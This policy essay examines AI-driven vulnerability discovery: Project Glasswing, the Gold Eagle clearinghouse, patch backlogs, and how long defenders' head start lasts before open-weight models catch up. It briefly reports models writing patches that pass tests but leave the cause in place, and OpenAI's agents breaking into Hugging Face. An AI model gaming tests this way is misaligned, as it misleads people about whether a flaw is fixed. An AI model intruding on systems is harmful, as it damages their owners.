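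Defenders have to hurry once a patch is public, because the fix shows attackers where the flaw was. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that a model anyone can download could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Moody's found that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026.

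### Project Glasswing

Anthropic began the programme on April 7, 2026, with about 50 partners and up to $100 million in credits for using its models. The partners build or maintain software that many organisations rely on, so a single repair can protect many customers. By May 22 the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model.

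Anthropic said in May that it was withholding the model because no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. Eighteen days later it released Fable 5 with new safeguards, so the partners had a model of this class to themselves for about two months. Davison (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* that Anthropic was by then already adding partners. Todd reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October Anthropic merged Glasswing with a programme that gives security professionals models with fewer safeguards, and that it now offers three levels of access.

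How much defenders gained depends on how much better Mythos Preview was than the models they already had. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one score for exploitation. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

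The evidence on finding flaws was weaker, because no benchmark for it was hard enough. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had reportedly already scanned their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) says it is simply untrue that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws.

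Epoch AI's distinction between finding and exploiting flaws supports Anthropic's case for holding the model back. Attackers need to do both, but defenders can repair a flaw without exploiting it. If Mythos Preview's main advantage was in building attacks, withholding it hindered attackers more than defenders, who could keep searching for flaws with older models. The distinction also means that much of what the partners achieved may have come from money and attention, which a government could provide without waiting for a new model.

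### Gold Eagle

When several companies search the same code with similar models, they find the same flaws. By November Anthropic had marked 1,654 of its findings as duplicates, up from two in September, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws. VulnCheck researcher Garrity had already found 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026).

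Executive Order 14409 directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for this problem. Under the text in the Federal Register, the clearinghouse is meant to stop teams duplicating each other's searches, confirm that flaws are real, decide which to repair first, and help distribute the patches. The White House announced it on July 14, 2026, under the name Gold Eagle. It was already operating by then, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, and the participation of open-source providers, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. It collects reports through VINCE, a platform developed with Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, CPO Magazine reports.

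The Next Web's *The White House’s Gold Eagle wants to patch cyber flaws* criticized the White House for saying little at the launch about how Gold Eagle works. States and businesses are also setting up their own schemes for sharing information about flaws, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). If companies divide their reports among several clearinghouses that do not coordinate, maintainers will keep receiving duplicates.

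A clearinghouse also doesn't add anyone to write patches. AI can help, but Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet found in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* that it often writes bad patches. They asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated flaws under varying conditions. The models seldom fixed a flaw completely without breaking something else. They often repaired only part of the vulnerable code, or added code that passed the tests but left the cause in place. Simpler flaws are probably easier to fix, but someone who knows the software still has to check the result.

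Small utilities instead lack the capacity to carry out repairs. Michael Coe of the American Public Power Association, which represents local utilities, told S&P Global (2026) that government and industry must be able to produce and carry out repairs as fast as AI finds flaws. With Department of Energy funding, his association runs a programme that assesses utilities' cybersecurity and helps them improve it. For the water company with the pump controllers, that kind of help may be more useful than a place in Gold Eagle.

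### Choosing the trusted partners

The executive order lets a developer work with the government to choose the trusted partners who get a covered model early. A separate provision directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered models "where appropriate". There are no public criteria for either, so a water company cannot tell whether it would qualify.

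The two provisions serve different needs. The maker of an operating system should get the model first because the maker's repairs reach every customer. A rural hospital cannot repair the operating system and has to wait for the patch, but it could use a model to find weak passwords or badly configured machines on its own network.

Jam Kraprayoon of IAPS doubts that access alone would do much for such a hospital. It has a small security team and a tight budget, so it needs tools that fit the way its staff work, and people to help install them. If the government measures success by the number of hospitals with access, it could easily overlook these needs.

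### How long the head start lasts

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner described the gap between the most advanced models and those anyone can get as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already argued that society should prepare for dangerous abilities and also try to control them.

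Toner thinks a government cannot keep an ability scarce for long, because the cost of reproducing it falls quickly. A government can more realistically gain more time to prepare, either by delaying the ability's spread a little or by seeing it coming sooner. Tests before release help a government see it coming.

The buffer that early access gives defenders ends, at the latest, when an open-weight model has the same ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) estimates how far open-weight models lag from benchmark scores, on which the best of them, GLM-5.3, did about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had put the lag at between four and seven months, down from between six and ten. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that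 the lag has stayed broadly the same since.

The government's review uses up part of this time. If officials keep a finished model for the full 30 days before partners get it, rival developers keep working, leaving five to six months instead of six to seven. The month is still useful if officials search for flaws themselves, as Theo Bearman of IAPS recommends.

Repairs take up much of the remaining time. The table allows two weeks for the patch and three months for installation, and shows how many days remain to find, check and report a flaw.

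| Lag of open-weight models | After the 30-day review | After patching and installation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 92 days | None (12 days short) |
| 6 months | 153 days | 49 days |
| 7 months | 183 days | 79 days |

These estimates may be too short. When Anthropic gave the two-week average in May, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported, and the quickest repairs naturally came first. The three-month estimate for installation is based on flaws that attackers were already exploiting, which organisations have the most reason to fix quickly.

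The lag could also shrink. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates that the best open-weight model was only 93 days behind in general abilities on December 3. If the lag in cybersecurity became that short, a full government review would leave partners about nine weeks, less than the 90 days that a single flaw is usually kept secret. A stolen model or a failed safeguard could end the buffer sooner.

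Defenders' head start with Mythos Preview lasted about seven months, from the start of Glasswing until November, when the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, which is slightly stronger than Mythos Preview, on three of AISI's simulated networks.

### How much they repaired

Anthropic's dashboard shows what happened to the flaws that its models found in open-source software, as of November 2.

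| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Outside firms had reviewed only a sixth of the possible flaws, and maintainers had patched only an eighth of those reported to them. Maintainers received 3,225 reports that had not been independently reviewed, so some were false alarms.

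VulnCheck's count is lower, with 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, the list behind the dashboard, and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that Anthropic's 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report, while VulnCheck used only the ledger's "fixed" label. Anthropic's figure seems the better measure of repairs. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, which may explain its sharp tone.

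The backlog of reported flaws is growing. Between early September and early November, VulnCheck's count of patched flaws rose by 15 and Anthropic's by 208, while maintainers received roughly 2,800 new reports. At the rate implied by Anthropic's count, maintainers would need more than three years to patch everything reported so far, though some reports need no patch.

Many reported flaws also turn out to be less serious than they first seem. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as serious, while maintainers rated 51.3% as serious. Daniel Stenberg, the lead maintainer of curl, assessed 25 of the reports he received from Anthropic this autumn and found that 19 were not security flaws and six were minor. In May some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

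Companies that own their code can fix it faster because they do not have to persuade a volunteer to do it. In three weeks, businesses used Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own software.

### What the counts leave out

The ledger covers only open-source software. Cornelißen points out that when Microsoft or Cisco repairs its own products, the fix does not appear there, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the partners' 10,000 serious flaws remain. The total for Glasswing could be much better than 629 suggests.

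Counting flaws also treats them as equally important, although attackers never use most of them. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports that attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws. At that rate, they would exploit about 68 of the 4,866 reported flaws. Nobody can reliably identify those 68 in advance, so maintainers can't tell which repairs could wait.

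The 1.4% share of flaws that are exploited may not last, either. It comes mostly from a time when few people had the skill to build an attack, and Mythos Preview made its clearest advance in that skill. The number of recorded flaws also more than doubled to over 100,000 in 2026, so even an unchanged share would imply about 1,400 exploited flaws, up from fewer than 700 the year before.

VulnCheck has traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and knows of only two that attackers have exploited. It sees this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But the number would also be low if defenders had repaired the important flaws in time. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how many organisations had installed each patch before attackers tried to use the flaw.

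### Whether some defenders should go first

Glasswing first gave Mythos Preview to "a few major technology companies", according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. This makes sense for repairing shared software, but partners can also benefit in other ways. At one partner bank, the model helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, a protection that customers of competing banks did not have.

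Withholding a model from the public also withholds it from most defenders, as OpenAI objected when the government limited GPT-5.6 in June. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that summer, Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. It didn't need anyone's approval to use the model. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence that stops one attack can then stop millions.

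But if everyone gets a model on the same day, attackers have the advantage. A criminal needs only one unrepaired flaw and can exploit it that day. A water company has to wait for the software's maintainers to write a fix, then for the manufacturer to release it, and then for a night when demand is low enough to install it. A critic quoted in the same article points out that hospitals can't adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

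So many critical flaws became public in October that people began calling it "Black October", Lambert (2026) writes in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He takes the heavy workload of security teams as a sign that the system is working. He may be right, but a small utility that receives ten urgent updates at once still has to decide which to install first.

A short head start for the makers of widely used software therefore seems justified. The case is weaker for a long head start, or for partners who don't repair software that others use. The government could limit partners to defensive work and announce when their exclusive access will end. It could also pay maintainers to review bug reports and write patches, since an extra month of early access achieves little if nobody reads the reports.

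### Biological risk

If a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, vaccine researchers might benefit from early access to the model. But they could not simply send out a fix the way software developers send out a patch. They would still have to run trials, manufacture doses and deliver them.

Toner suggests that people could instead use the buffer to screen orders for synthetic DNA, develop vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens, stockpile protective equipment and expand disease monitoring. Six months would be far too short for most of this unless the work had begun before the model appeared.

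Among biological defenses, screening DNA orders is the most similar to repairing software. If testers found that a model could help a customer disguise a dangerous order, DNA suppliers could update their screening software. They would need to know about the method of disguise but would not need the model, and withholding the model would leave fewer places where someone could steal it. For biology, the government should therefore share warnings early and be much more reluctant to share models.

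Toner thought the buffer for one biological danger had already begun by 2025. OpenAI had reported that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and she wanted work on defences to start then. The early-access process in Executive Order 14409 would not prompt that work, because it covers only models with advanced hacking skills.
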